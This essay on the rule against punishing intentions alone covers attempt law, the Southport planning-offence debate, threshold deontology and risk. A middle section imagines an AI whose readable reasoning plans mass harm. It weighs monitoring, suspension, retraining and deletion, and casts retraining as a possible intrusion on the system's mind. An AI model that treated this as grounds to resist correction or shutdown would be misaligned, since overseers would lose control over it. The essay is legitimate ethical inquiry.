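# Catastrophic Risk and the Rule Against Acting on Intentions Alone

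## What is the rule against acting on intentions alone, and what would an exception permit?

Under the act requirement, a rule of both criminal law and common morality, nobody may punish or restrain a person for an intention until that person has taken some step to carry it out. Someone who has firmly decided to poison a neighbour and has done nothing about it has committed no crime in England or the United States, but putting poison in the neighbour's tea would be a crime. Lawyers express this idea in an old Latin maxim, *cogitationis poenam nemo patitur* (nobody suffers a penalty for a thought), and call its legal form the overt-act requirement, "overt" meaning outward.

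Hardly anyone disputes the rule unless the intention is to kill a great many people, when waiting for an act may mean waiting too long. An exception would let the authorities intervene earlier. What it would permit, and what its drawbacks would be, depends on where the line between planning and acting now falls and why people drew it there.

### Where planning becomes an act

To convict someone of an attempted crime in England, a jury must find that the defendant intended to commit the offence and did something towards it that was "more than merely preparatory", according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases*. Someone can plan a good deal without meeting the second requirement, as the 1991 appeal *Regina v Campbell* shows. Police had seen a man lurking near a sub-post office in a crash helmet and sunglasses. He came back a little later without the sunglasses, carrying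 an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier. Officers arrested him within a yard of the post office, and he admitted that he had intended to rob it. His appeal against conviction for attempted robbery still succeeded, because everything he had done was preparation.

Criminal liability begins much earlier for conspiracy, because agreeing with someone else is itself the act. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the agreed course of conduct would be criminal and intended to play some part in it, but they need not show that each conspirator intended the crime to take place. Two people who agree to rob a post office can therefore be guilty as soon as they agree, while a man who plans the same robbery alone can get almost to the door without being guilty of attempted robbery.

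The rule has a political history in treason law. English lawyers once treated "compassing" the king's death as treason, and they accepted a mere meeting of plotters as the outward act. The drafters of the US Constitution wanted a stricter rule, so they confined treason to levying war or giving the enemy aid and comfort, and required two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court. The US Supreme Court applied that requirement in *Cramer v. United States* (1945). FBI agents had watched Anthony Cramer drink and talk with two German saboteurs in New York in 1942, but no pair of witnesses could testify to what the men said, and nothing showed that Cramer had given them information, shelter or supplies at those meetings. The justices reversed the conviction, reasoning that a citizen may privately favour the enemy but that "thoughts and attitudes alone cannot make a treason".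 Cramer had also kept about $3,600 safe for one of the saboteurs. The justices remarked that this would have made "a quite different case", but the prosecutors had withdrawn it for lack of proof.

Legislators can criminalise very early preparation for an attack while still requiring some act. After the London bombings of 2005, the British Parliament made it a crime to take steps towards a terrorist attack. Researching a target can be enough, according to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*, if there is evidence tying the preparation to an ideological cause. That condition left a gap for cases like Southport, where Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in July 2024 and prosecutors found no evidence of any such cause. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws independently of the government, recommended in *Independent Review on Classification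 of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025) that the government consider a new offence. He had in mind a police raid that found careful handwritten plans for a massacre which the writer had shown to nobody. The BBC's *New law needed for Southport-type attacks, says terror watchdog* reported that no prosecution would have been possible. In April 2026, ministers acknowledged the gap in the UK Government's *Oral statement to Parliament* and promised to legislate.

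Even the offence that Hall proposed requires an act, since the suspect must "engage in any conduct" in preparation for killing two or more people. It is fair to ask how much this requirement limits the offence. If looking up a school's opening hours is enough, the act is little more than a pretext for punishing the intention. Gabriel Mendlow, in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate-crime laws punish people for their intentions while purporting to punish what they did.

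The law usually requires proof of conduct even when it restrains people without convicting them. Britain's Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures, which are restrictive civil orders, require proof of "terrorism-related activity". Several American states detain people they class as sexually violent predators, but only with proof of earlier violent conduct.

### The reasons for the rule

Intentions can be dangerous, so the common argument that the rule is justified because mere intentions are harmless is a poor one. Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), points out that a settled intention to kill makes a killing more likely, since people feel pressure to follow through on their decisions and tend to discount evidence against them. If the person is competent and has the means to kill, the intention may be as dangerous as reckless driving or keeping volatile explosives,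 both of which are crimes. An intention to cause a catastrophe is even more dangerous. Four other reasons for the rule are stronger.

One reason for the rule is that people can change their minds. The philosopher R.A. Duff argues that treating someone as a responsible agent means leaving him a *locus poenitentiae*, a chance to abandon the plan himself. Others may warn him or argue with him, but they may not coerce him on the assumption that he will go ahead. Mendlow replies that giving him the benefit of the doubt looks naive when the evidence of his resolve is unambiguous. A large danger weakens Duff's reason, because other people run a bigger risk while they wait for the planner to repent, while the chance to repent is worth the same to him whatever he is planning. Duff's argument allows laws against preparation when the intended crime is unusually dangerous or hard to detect, but never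 laws against bare intention. Timing also matters, because there is more time to persuade someone who plans to act next month than someone who plans to act tonight.

Intentions are also hard to prove, though it can sometimes be done. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone overstated the difficulty when he wrote that no earthly court can "search the heart", and so must judge by outward acts. People rely on one another's stated intentions all the time, and Mendlow notes that American prosecutors can prove a carjacker's willingness to kill from a confession, an accomplice's testimony or a private diary. Finding dangerous intentions at scale is harder. Hall, who has watched the police try, reports that many young people make dreadful boasts online, that only a tiny fraction of them ever take a step towards violence, and that no algorithm can tell the attackers from the fantasists. Such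 a search would therefore mostly flag people who are not dangerous.

A bigger potential catastrophe makes missing a real plotter more harmful, which may be a reason to accept more mistakes, but it does not make the diary more reliable. Fear may well make people judge it less accurately. The American framers worried about convictions resulting from "perjury, passion, or inadequate evidence", and Benjamin Franklin supported the two-witness rule because treason prosecutions were "generally virulent".

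A third reason is that thought itself deserves protection. Human rights lawyers call the inner sphere of thought and belief the *forum internum*. The treaties protect it without exception, though they allow limits on the outward expression of belief. Wallace-Wolf (2021) explains in *Think Again* that even an odious intention belongs inside that sphere, because thinking partly consists in believing and intending whatever seems warranted to the thinker. A person's interest in thinking therefore covers bad conclusions as well as good ones.

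Mendlow reaches a similar conclusion in two steps. First, the state may punish a type of wrong only if it may, in principle, use force to stop that wrong simply because it is wrong. Second, people have a right of mental integrity, so the state may never force its way into a mind, with drugs or by any other means, simply because the thoughts there are wrong. Punishing thought is therefore unjust to the thinker, even when the thought is wicked, dangerous and proven. The practical reasons against policing thought cannot establish that each person punished is wronged, because they show only that the policy would go badly.

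Yet this argument is much stronger against punishment than against prevention. Mendlow accepts that police may use a stun grenade to break the concentration of a terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb, because public necessity justifies it, regardless of how wicked the thought is. He also sees no objection in principle to detaining people for their thoughts alone if the state could show that nothing milder would protect the public, though he doubts that any state ever could. This is still a large concession, because most people who want an exception for catastrophes want to prevent something and have little interest in punishing anyone. A great danger can outweigh the protection of thought when the aim is prevention, but not when it is punishment.

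Lastly, the power to police thought is dangerous in anyone's hands. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes Blackstone's list of old English treasons, which included believing that the king had been lawfully married to Anne of Cleves, once some overt act had revealed the belief. By the Court's account, the framers feared abuse of the treason charge almost as much as treason itself. This history is a better argument against policing thought than the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen's claim that if every improper thought were a crime, "all mankind would be criminals". As Mendlow observes, a legal system could pick out only the gravest thoughts, just as it picks out only the gravest acts. Even Hall, who proposes a planning offence, warns that such offences "hand major power to the authorities", because so much depends on officials and juries reading a person's intentions correctly.

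This worry still applies when the stakes are catastrophic, and it is probably stronger. The larger the disaster an official alleges, the more power the official can ask for, and outsiders cannot easily check a claim about what someone intends.

### Three things an exception could be

People who agree that there should be an exception for catastrophes may still have quite different things in mind.

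One kind of exception is a clause built into the rule. On this view, the rule was always "no restraint for intentions alone, unless the intended harm is catastrophic", much as a speed limit may have an exemption for ambulances. An official who acts within the clause breaks no rule and wrongs nobody, and so owes no apology or compensation.

Another is an override, which justifies an act that still wrongs someone. Mendlow illustrates it with a boat owner who ties up at a stranger's dock, against the stranger's wishes, to save the boat from a storm. Tying up is permissible, but if the storm throws the boat against the dock, the boat owner must pay for the damage. That duty would be hard to explain if the emergency had eliminated the stranger's right. The right persisted, and the boat owner justifiably infringed it. Mendlow reads *Washington v. Harper* (1990) the same way. The Supreme Court there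 allowed a state to medicate a mentally ill prisoner by force if he was dangerous and the treatment was in his medical interest. Because the prisoner's right survives, the state must intrude no more than it needs to and must stop as soon as it can.

The last is an act that breaks the rule and is judged afterwards. The rule itself has no exception here. A police chief who locks up a man because of what he wrote in his diary knowingly breaks the law. She must then answer to a court, a legislature or the public, who may punish, forgive or even thank her, and nobody can promise her the outcome beforehand.

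An exception built into the rule gives officials permission in advance, which encourages them to argue that their case fits. An override also lets them act, but they still have obligations to the person they act against. Someone who steps outside the rule carries the risk personally, which should discourage casual violations but could also discourage a justified rescue.

### An AI system with a plan

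Suppose a company runs an AI system that writes out its reasoning before it acts, where staff can read it. One morning they find a detailed plan to cause mass harm next month, which the system has returned to over several days. The system has not yet acted on the plan. It has sent no messages, bought nothing, copied no files, and carried on with its ordinary work.

The closest human case is the handwritten massacre plan that nobody else has seen. The example treats the written reasoning as thought, though writing out the steps could be seen as an act because it helps the plan along. Careful thinking always helps a plan along, and if that counted as carrying out an intention, the act requirement would not protect anyone who planned carefully.

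The company could respond in several ways, running roughly from mild to severe:

1. Closer watching: staff read more of the system's reasoning and check its outputs before they take effect.
2. Restriction: they take away some of its tools, its network access or its more sensitive tasks.
3. Suspension: they stop running it but keep it intact, so that they could start it again.
4. Retraining: they alter the system so that it no longer forms such plans.
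5. Deletion: they destroy every copy.

The order is open to argument, particularly over retraining. Mendlow imagines a device that could detect a malevolent intention and remove it from a person's mind without other damage, and he objects in principle to using it on the sole ground that the intention is wrong. No such device exists for humans, but retraining an AI system attempts much the same thing. Anyone who takes mental integrity seriously might think retraining a deeper intrusion than suspension, which leaves the mind as it was. Watching is at the mild end, and Mendlow thinks the state may watch even a human suspect without infringing the right to mental integrity.

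The question is most serious if the system is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The company would then be deciding what to do to somebody who has planned something but not yet done it, and would have to consider what it owes them. If the system is not a moral patient, deleting it wrongs no one, and the remaining reasons to hesitate are that people rely on it and that staff may have misread the plan.

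All five responses burden the system, even if the company calls them maintenance or a safety patch and sincerely intends no punishment. The company's purpose can help to justify a response, just as the police's purpose helps to justify throwing the stun grenade.

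## Can a large enough harm override a moral prohibition?

Mendlow concedes that a state might detain someone for a thought if nothing milder would protect the public. This assumes that a large enough harm can override a moral prohibition, which some philosophers deny. They argue mostly about killing and torturing innocent people, which are far worse than anything usually proposed for someone who merely intends harm. These cases are still the right place to begin, because if averting a disaster can justify killing an innocent bystander, it can presumably justify locking up the person planning it.

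### The case for prohibitions without exceptions

Deontology is the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Consequentialists instead judge acts only by their results. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and transplanting the organs. A consequentialist who considers only those six lives has to approve, and deontologists take that as a reason to reject consequentialism.

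Absolutists, the strictest deontologists, hold that some prohibitions bind whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". There is a serious idea behind the saying, even though it sounds fanatical. If the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient because that patient's body is not there for other people to use, it is hard to see why they may use it once enough of them need it.

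Elizabeth Anscombe went further and held that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking such a rule to avert a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) dismisses this as rhetorical excess, but Anscombe may have had a point about character, because someone who will reconsider the rule whenever the estimated harm is large enough can be persuaded to do almost anything by whoever supplies the estimates.

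Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who defends an absolute ban on torture, has tried to explain how a rule could be absolute. One explanation, as summarized in Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), is that immoral methods taint whatever they obtain, so safety gained through torture is not the good it would otherwise be. Another compares moral rules to the rules of chess, which forbid moving a rook diagonally however much the match matters. Waldron admits that there are no easy answers. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, objects that his arguments either depend on religious conviction or show only that the ban is a useful rule.

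Officials may need only a useful rule. *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, lists what an interrogator would have to know before torturing a prisoner to find a bomb: that it will go off, that nothing else can stop it, that the prisoner helped to plant it, that torture will produce the information, and that the practice will not spread to other cases. Nobody ever knows all of this. If someone merely intends to plant a bomb, the authorities would also have to know that he will not change his mind.

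This practical argument leaves open what would be right if somebody did know. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) describes a case in which nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. The only way to deactivate them is to reach a detonator hidden inside an innocent bystander, a procedure that will kill him. An absolutist has to let the devices go off. Most people cannot believe that this is right, including many who are sure that the surgeon must not harm the healthy patient.

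### Fixed and sliding thresholds

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as near-inviolable limits on what anyone may do, but leaves open whether people may violate them to avert a moral catastrophe. In *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), which was prompted by a report on Israeli interrogations, Michael Moore argued that they may. His position is called threshold deontology, or moderate deontology. Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) summarises it as the view that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the same act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough people are at risk.

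Moore compares the threshold to the top of a dam, behind which water can rise a long way before any spills over. He sets the threshold very high. In his view, almost every decision a real interrogator faces, and perhaps every one, falls below it, and in those cases the ban on torturing the innocent works just as an absolute ban would. Thomas Nagel has suggested fifty lives as the point at which someone may kill an innocent person, and he wanted the case for doing so to be "extremely certain" as well as weighty. Harms that are merely probable raise a separate problem.

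Threshold deontologists disagree about whether the same threshold applies to every wrong. With a fixed threshold, a given amount of harm overrides any prohibition. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an official may not lie to save 900 people but may torture a child to save 1,001, which hardly anyone believes. With a sliding-scale threshold, a more serious wrong needs a greater harm at stake to justify it, so it takes much less to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing him. The sliding scale is clearly more plausible, and it matters for acting on intentions because the measures people propose against dangerous planners range from watching them to killing them.

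### Alexander's hostages

Larry Alexander, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry with Moore, has argued against a threshold using a series of hostage cases. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) describes these cases and tries to answer each one. The cases all assume that torturing one innocent person is justified only if it saves at least 100 lives.

In the first case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb set for noon. The police begin to torture his mother, who had nothing to do with the plot, because they believe he will give in. He tells them where one hostage is. Now only 99 people are in danger, so the police must stop. They have tortured her to save one person, which by their own standard is far too few to justify torture.

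Cook replies that the police should not stop, because the torture is justified from start to finish by the fact that it will save all 100 people. On this view, officers have to judge the torture as a whole, and if the terrorist was always going to stop talking after fifty hostages had been saved, it was never permissible. This removes the paradox but creates two problems. Officers cannot know at the start how much the terrorist will reveal, so they cannot know whether they are acting permissibly until the torture is over. And two police forces that each have 99 hostages left to save would have opposite duties if one had already begun the torture and the other had not.

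The second case is worse. There are only 99 hostages, one short of the threshold, and all of them are near a single bomb. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, so that 100 people will die if it explodes. They torture the mother, her son reveals where the bomb is, and everyone survives, including the man in the wheelchair, who had already been at some risk of injury where he was. The police made torture permissible by putting one more person in danger.

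Cook answers that luring the man was itself wrong, since the police used him as a means of making the torture permissible. Two wrongs need more to justify them than one does, and 100 lives are only just enough to justify the torture. A million lives would have justified both. But Cook accepts that once the man was beside the bomb, torturing the mother was permissible, so a wrong act still made the torture permissible. A better answer would be that nobody may count a danger he created himself. Threshold deontologists already accept something close to this, because they deny that volunteers could make the torture permissible by walking towards the bomb.

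If a rule permits an otherwise prohibited act once 100 lives are at stake, an official whose case falls just short has a strong reason to exaggerate the number. Exaggerating is much easier than pushing more people towards a bomb, which real officials seldom do. Someone independent therefore needs to count the lives at risk.

In Alexander's third case there are again 100 hostages, but the police hold the terrorist's innocent brother and sister and torture both, unsure whether torturing one would be enough. The threshold allows them to torture only one, so it is unclear which sibling they have wronged. Cook suggests that if one would have been enough, the police committed a single impersonal wrong, done to neither sibling. This concedes too much, because deontologists usually count it as an advantage of their view that it explains why a particular victim has a complaint, and both siblings surely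 have one here.

All three cases reflect Alexander's suspicion that the view treats innocent people as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached. Johnson has the best reply. She imagines Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars, and Janik, who saves 10,001 by killing the bystander with the detonator inside him. Claudia can be delighted with what she has done, but if Janik were delighted, we would think something was badly wrong with him. He ought to feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mixture of guilt and anguish with some pride at having done what was necessary. He may well owe reparations too. Johnson concludes that the prohibition still applied to Janik even though he was right to break it.

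Janik is in the same position as Mendlow's boat owner, so harm above the threshold overrides the rule rather than falling under an exception built into it. Remorse alone would show little respect for the dead bystander and require little of the killer. The victim or his family can hold the killer to compensation, an apology and an obligation to use the least harmful means.

### Where to put the line, and whether it matters

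Even people who like the idea of a threshold struggle to say where it is. In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis imagines a series of 400 acts. In the first, someone murders one person to save one; in the second, someone murders one to save two; and so on up to 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that the first act is wrong and the last is right. The murder must therefore become right somewhere in between, but Ellis can find no reason why this should happen at one number rather than another.

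Ellis points out that it does not help to give the usual response, that the boundary is vague like the one between red and orange. Anyone who places the change somewhere between 50 and 60 still has to explain why it does not happen between 7 and 20. People's agreement settles where the vague region lies for colours, but it cannot settle a moral question in the same way, because people have to be able to ask whether their whole society is wrong. Cook thinks agreement can settle it, and proposes to locate thresholds by pooling common-sense intuitions, which people could revise as they learned more. This method seems poorly suited to emergencies, because polling would probably produce the lowest threshold just after an attack.

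In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies that there is nothing special about the threshold. The duty not to kill ordinarily outweighs the duty to save lives because it is more stringent, but in a catastrophe the duty to save lives becomes the more stringent one. Moore thinks a deontologist who can explain the first result should have little trouble explaining the second. But the explanation needs an independent measure of stringency, as Moore recognises, and without one it only restates the problem.

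Ellis himself draws an answer from the law. Lawmakers often have to choose exact numbers, and nobody can show that a particular speed limit is precisely right. The choice is still not worryingly arbitrary, because the purpose of speed limits, roughly to prevent deaths and injuries, fixes a sensible range from which lawmakers can pick. The same could be true of an exception to the act requirement. Its drafters would have to say what the exception was for and defend the range, but they would not need to discover the true moral threshold.

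Another complaint is that threshold deontologists are really consequentialists. The encyclopedia entry credits Amartya Sen with the materials for the argument, which is easy to put in symbols. Let *w* be the seriousness of a wrong, *H* the harm it would avert, and *k* a large number that expresses how much worse it is to do harm than to let it happen. On a simple sliding scale:

*the act is permissible when H > k × w*

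A consequentialist would act in exactly the same cases if she added up good and bad results in the normal way but counted her own wrongdoing as *k* times as bad as the same harm from any other source. With *k* at 50, both would kill one innocent person to save 51 but not to save 49.

Cook (2017) answers in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* that a ratio of fifty to one is hardly an even mixture of the two theories, and that in practice threshold deontologists nearly always agree with absolutists. This is true, but it does not show that threshold deontology differs from consequentialism. The two differ over Janik's remorse and what he owes. The consequentialist regards the bystander's death as a harm she has already counted, while the deontologist thinks the bystander had a claim against being killed that someone must still answer.

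The formula is more awkward when the numbers are very large. If *k* is 1,000, killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves more than 10,000 lives. Killing ten million would have to save more than ten billion, which is more people than are alive, so if only present lives count, the rule would forbid it even to prevent human extinction. Some people will accept that. Anyone who does not must let *k* fall as the stakes rise, and explain how fast it should fall.

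### The sincere inquisitor

Pruss (2022), in *Deontology and the Spanish Inquisition*, argues that threshold deontology permits too much. The inquisitors believed that heretics were bound for eternal misery and that torture had a significant chance of saving some of them. If those beliefs had been true, the stakes would have been infinite and so would have exceeded any threshold. Pruss adds the principle that nobody deserves moral criticism for an act that would have been right if their factual beliefs had been correct, so a threshold deontologist can criticise the inquisitors only for their beliefs about heaven and hell, not for torturing people. Since we should obviously criticise them for torturing people, Pruss concludes that some prohibitions are absolute.

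The principle about factual mistakes is the weakest step. A commenter on Pruss's post objects that people can be to blame for how they came to believe something, as when a man ignores plenty of evidence and believes an addicted friend who says he is clean. Pruss replies that we may then blame the man for the belief but not for what he does because of it. This seems wrong. If a surgeon amputates the wrong leg because he did not bother to look at the chart, we blame him for the amputation. The more terrible the act, the more carefully a person has to check the beliefs that would justify it. A man who tortures others because of a doctrine he has never seriously tested has not checked carefully enough.

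Pruss also replies that we condemn the inquisitors without first investigating how good their evidence was. That is fair, and some inquisitors may have reasoned as carefully as anyone in their time could. A threshold deontologist has to say that such a man did something dreadful for reasons that would have been good if his factual beliefs had been true. In his 1989 article, Moore denies the legal defence of necessity to people who are sincerely wrong about morality, such as terrorists who believe that killing civilians is right, but this doesn't help the threshold deontologist because Pruss's inquisitors are wrong about the facts. Absolutism has a problem too, since an absolutist would have to forbid torture even if it really did save millions of people from endless suffering.

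Pruss identifies a danger in thresholds but does not refute them. A person who believes that the stakes are infinite needs only a slight chance of success to conclude that the threshold has been passed, so the size of the claimed disaster takes the place of evidence. A threshold deontologist can resist this by following Nagel and requiring near-certainty as well as enormous stakes. Anyone who wants to use a threshold to justify coercion should also have to prove the factual claims to someone who does not already believe them, which an inquisitor could not have done.

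### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of a threshold in war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Armies may not deliberately attack civilians, but Walzer allows an exception in what he calls a supreme emergency, a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. The exception therefore does not cover an army that is about to lose an ordinary war, or one facing a monstrous regime that poses no immediate threat.

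Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. By late 1940 France had fallen, no other major power was fighting beside Britain, and bombers were its only means of striking Germany. They were too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a city. An official study in 1941 found that only about one in three of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Walzer thinks a Nazi victory was near enough and terrible enough at that point for the exception to apply, although he is not comfortable with the conclusion.

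But the raids continued after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and a German victory had become unlikely. Most of the civilians they killed died in those later years. In February 1945, with Germany close to defeat, British and American aircraft destroyed the centre of Dresden and killed around 25,000 people. By then the justification had changed, and defenders of the bombing argued that it would shorten the war and save lives overall. That is an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, which the ban on attacking civilians is supposed to exclude. Britain had also put much of its industry and manpower into heavy bombers, which would have been hard to leave unused.

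The case suggests that an exception needs a test for when it ends as well as for when it starts. A government that justified the policy once, in 1940, could continue the raids without checking whether that justification still held, but it could not do so if it had to justify each new raid.

Walzer also believes that leaders who use the exception do wrong even when they are right to use it, and must bear the guilt. After the war, the British government honoured Bomber Command and its chief, Arthur Harris, less than it honoured others, and Walzer took this as an indirect admission that the bombing had violated a rule. Ellis would object that calling the act wrong but necessary does not resolve the difficulty, since someone must still say when a wrong act becomes necessary. That objection is correct in theory, but in politics it matters whether a leader expects thanks or an inquiry.

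### Intending harm and being liable to it

In these cases, everyone the police torture or kill is innocent. The terrorist's mother has done nothing, and neither has the bystander with the detonator inside him. Someone who intends a massacre is in a different position, and the measures considered against them are usually milder, so less harm needs to be at stake to override the prohibition.

If it takes fifty lives to justify killing an innocent person, it must take far fewer to justify confining one for a week. States already confine people with dangerous infectious diseases, who are accused of nothing, and the stakes are often well short of a catastrophe. On a sliding scale, then, justifying a brief and humane restraint takes less than the prospect of mass death. That prospect becomes important when the authorities want to do something much worse, such as detaining a person for years or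 killing him.

The planner's own responsibility could matter even more. Philosophers call a person liable to defensive harm if others may harm him to stop a threat without wronging him. A gunman aiming at a crowd is liable to be shot, and the police may shoot him to save even one life, because doing so overrides no right of his. Uwe Steinhoff calls himself a threshold deontologist, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture*, he bases his narrow defence of torture on self-defence and not on good consequences.

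Jeff McMahan, a leading writer on the ethics of defence, holds that people become liable by being morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm. On this view, an intention may make someone liable before he has acted on it. Suppose a laboratory worker who looks after a lethal virus firmly decides to release it next month. He has taken no step towards doing so, and his access to the virus is part of his job. But his decision has made everyone around him less safe, and he is responsible for it. If the laboratory suspends his access, or the police hold him briefly because nothing else will work, he seems to have no grounds for complaint.

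Duff's point about the chance to repent weighs against liability, because the threat to the public still depends on choices that the laboratory worker has not made. The same is true of the gunman, who could lower his gun, but he has only one choice left and the crowd has no time. The cases differ in degree, and liability probably varies accordingly. An intention alone can make a person liable to modest, necessary measures if he has the means to carry it out. It does not make him liable to be killed a month ahead, when there are many gentler ways to stop him. A man who wants to release a virus but could never get one threatens nobody, so he is not liable to any measures.

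Liability is difficult to rely on in practice because it depends on the facts and not on what the police believe. If they have misread a diary, or its author would have changed his mind in a week, the man they lock up was never a threat and they have wronged him. A mistake about a gunman often comes to light, but a mistake about a planner who is stopped early may never do so, because nobody finds out what he would have done. The authorities should therefore treat everyone they restrain for an intention as possibly innocent. That means justifying the restraint as an override, with enough at stake to warrant restraining an innocent person, and accepting the duties that come with an override.

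The AI system that has written out a plan for mass harm may not be liable on McMahan's account, which requires moral responsibility. A system could be a moral patient without being responsible for what it plans, much as a small child with a loaded gun is dangerous but not to blame. The company would then need an override to act against the system, even if it had read the plan correctly. A small threatened harm would be enough to justify closer monitoring or restricting the system's tools, but deletion would require a very large one if it is anything like killing. Deletion would also have to be necessary, because a threshold justifies only as much wrong as it takes to avert the harm. Even a danger to everyone alive would not justify deleting a system if suspending it would remove the danger.

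## How likely must the catastrophe be?

A certain danger to everyone alive would justify a great deal, but an intention never makes the danger certain. Take the laboratory worker who means to release a lethal virus next month, and suppose his managers know this only from his diary. They may have misread it, since people put fiction and bad jokes in diaries. He may change his mind. Or he may try and fail, because the sample has spoiled or a colleague notices it is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology points out that a person can intend a result, and even try to bring it about, without creating a real risk of it.

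The chance of harm is therefore a product:

*chance of harm = chance that he means it × chance that he still means it next month × chance that his attempt succeeds*

If the managers put these at 80%, 50% and 10%, the chance of harm is 4%, and there is a 60% chance that the worker would never have tried. The act requirement is partly a rule about evidence, because an act changes these estimates. Once he has carried a vial out to his car, the managers can be almost sure that he means it, and the chance of harm is around 10% or higher.

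The decision depends on how much an intervention would lower the chance of harm, and suspending a man whose friend has a key may lower it very little. For an unprecedented danger, there may be no figures for calculating expected harm, which is a problem for the precautionary principle. Even with good figures, it is unclear how they should affect a moral prohibition.

### Prohibitions under uncertainty

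In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what an absolute prohibition implies when nobody is sure whether an act would break it. One of his examples is Anscombe's rule that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. If the rule applied whenever there was the slightest chance of innocence, courts could never convict anyone, because some doubt always remains. If it applied only when innocence was certain, it would hardly ever apply, and a judge could punish a defendant who was 99% likely to be innocent whenever the benefits were large enough.

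The natural compromise is a probability threshold. Say the rule forbids punishment outright when the chance of innocence is above 10%, and allows the benefits to be weighed when it is below. Suppose two defendants in unrelated cases each have a 6% chance of being innocent, and punishing either would do enormous good. The judge may punish each of them, whatever she does about the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so the rule forbids punishing both. Huemer finds it very hard to believe that two independent acts could each be permissible and the pair forbidden.

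Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had already made a related argument about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a sniper can stop them. The sniper believes that he may kill deliberate attackers but never people who endanger others unknowingly, and he cannot tell which these skiers are. A probability threshold can allow him to shoot either skier but forbid him to shoot both. He might try to avoid this by judging each shot separately, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* replies with a case in which he could hit both skiers with a single bullet. It would be very odd if he were allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

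A defender of thresholds could instead say that the acts are not independent, because the first uses up some of the permitted risk. Huemer answers that this would make any real institution unworkable. A juror who had already helped convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new juror on the same case needed to be only 95% sure.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch have a better reply. Because only individuals have rights, they apply the threshold separately to each person's risk of being wronged, which allows the sniper to shoot both skiers. This would also explain how a criminal justice system can be acceptable even though it is bound to convict some innocent people. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.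 Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. If the limit is a 10% risk to any one person, he may not shoot the brother but he may destroy the city. A limit on the risk to each person is clearly not enough on its own, and relying on it would be especially dangerous for a state, which can spread small risks over millions of people.

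Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks it is a mistake to assess a risk of killing someone by multiplying the wrongness of killing by its probability. In his view, deontological rules apply to kinds of act, and endangering someone is a different kind of act from killing him. Firing a few shots at a friend counts as endangering him, while driving him home does not, even if the driver is such a bad shot that the drive is more likely to kill him.

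Tenenbaum also accepts that a series of permissible acts can be wrong as a whole. Suppose one unknown person in a large office building has a severe allergy to dogs, but would be in danger only if she got stuck in a lift with one. An employee who occasionally brings his dog to work does nothing wrong. If he becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, he acts wrongly, although each ride is as safe as before. This seems right, and it means that a policy of detaining people for their intentions needs its own justification, beyond the case for each detention. But Tenenbaum gives officials little help in deciding how much danger is too much. He suggests that permission to use force could depend on knowing that the target is a culpable attacker, and that people may cease to know something when a mistake would do more harm. In the diary case, the managers may not know that the worker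 is dangerous, but they can hardly claim to know that he is harmless when there is a lethal virus in the freezer.

Seth Lazar prefers to keep multiplying probabilities by values but to adjust the values. In one version of this approach, each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, and the total never passes a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 units and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000, no number of lives saved can justify killing someone for certain, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so. That gives an absolutist a sensible way to handle risk, but it also means that saving the last billion lives adds almost nothing once the first few billion are safe.

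Huemer himself would give up absolute prohibitions. If a wrong has a large but finite weight, then a chance of committing it has that weight multiplied by the chance, and the puzzle about pairs disappears. Added to the sliding scale, where *H* is the harm, *w* the seriousness of the wrong and *k* the extra weight on doing harm, this gives:

*the act is permissible when p × H > q × k × w*

Here *p* is the amount by which the act lowers the chance of the harm, and *q* is the chance that the act wrongs somebody. American judges have used a similar calculation, Learned Hand's formula. It is consistent and easy to apply, and it gives reasonable answers for ordinary dangers.

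### Eight billion lives

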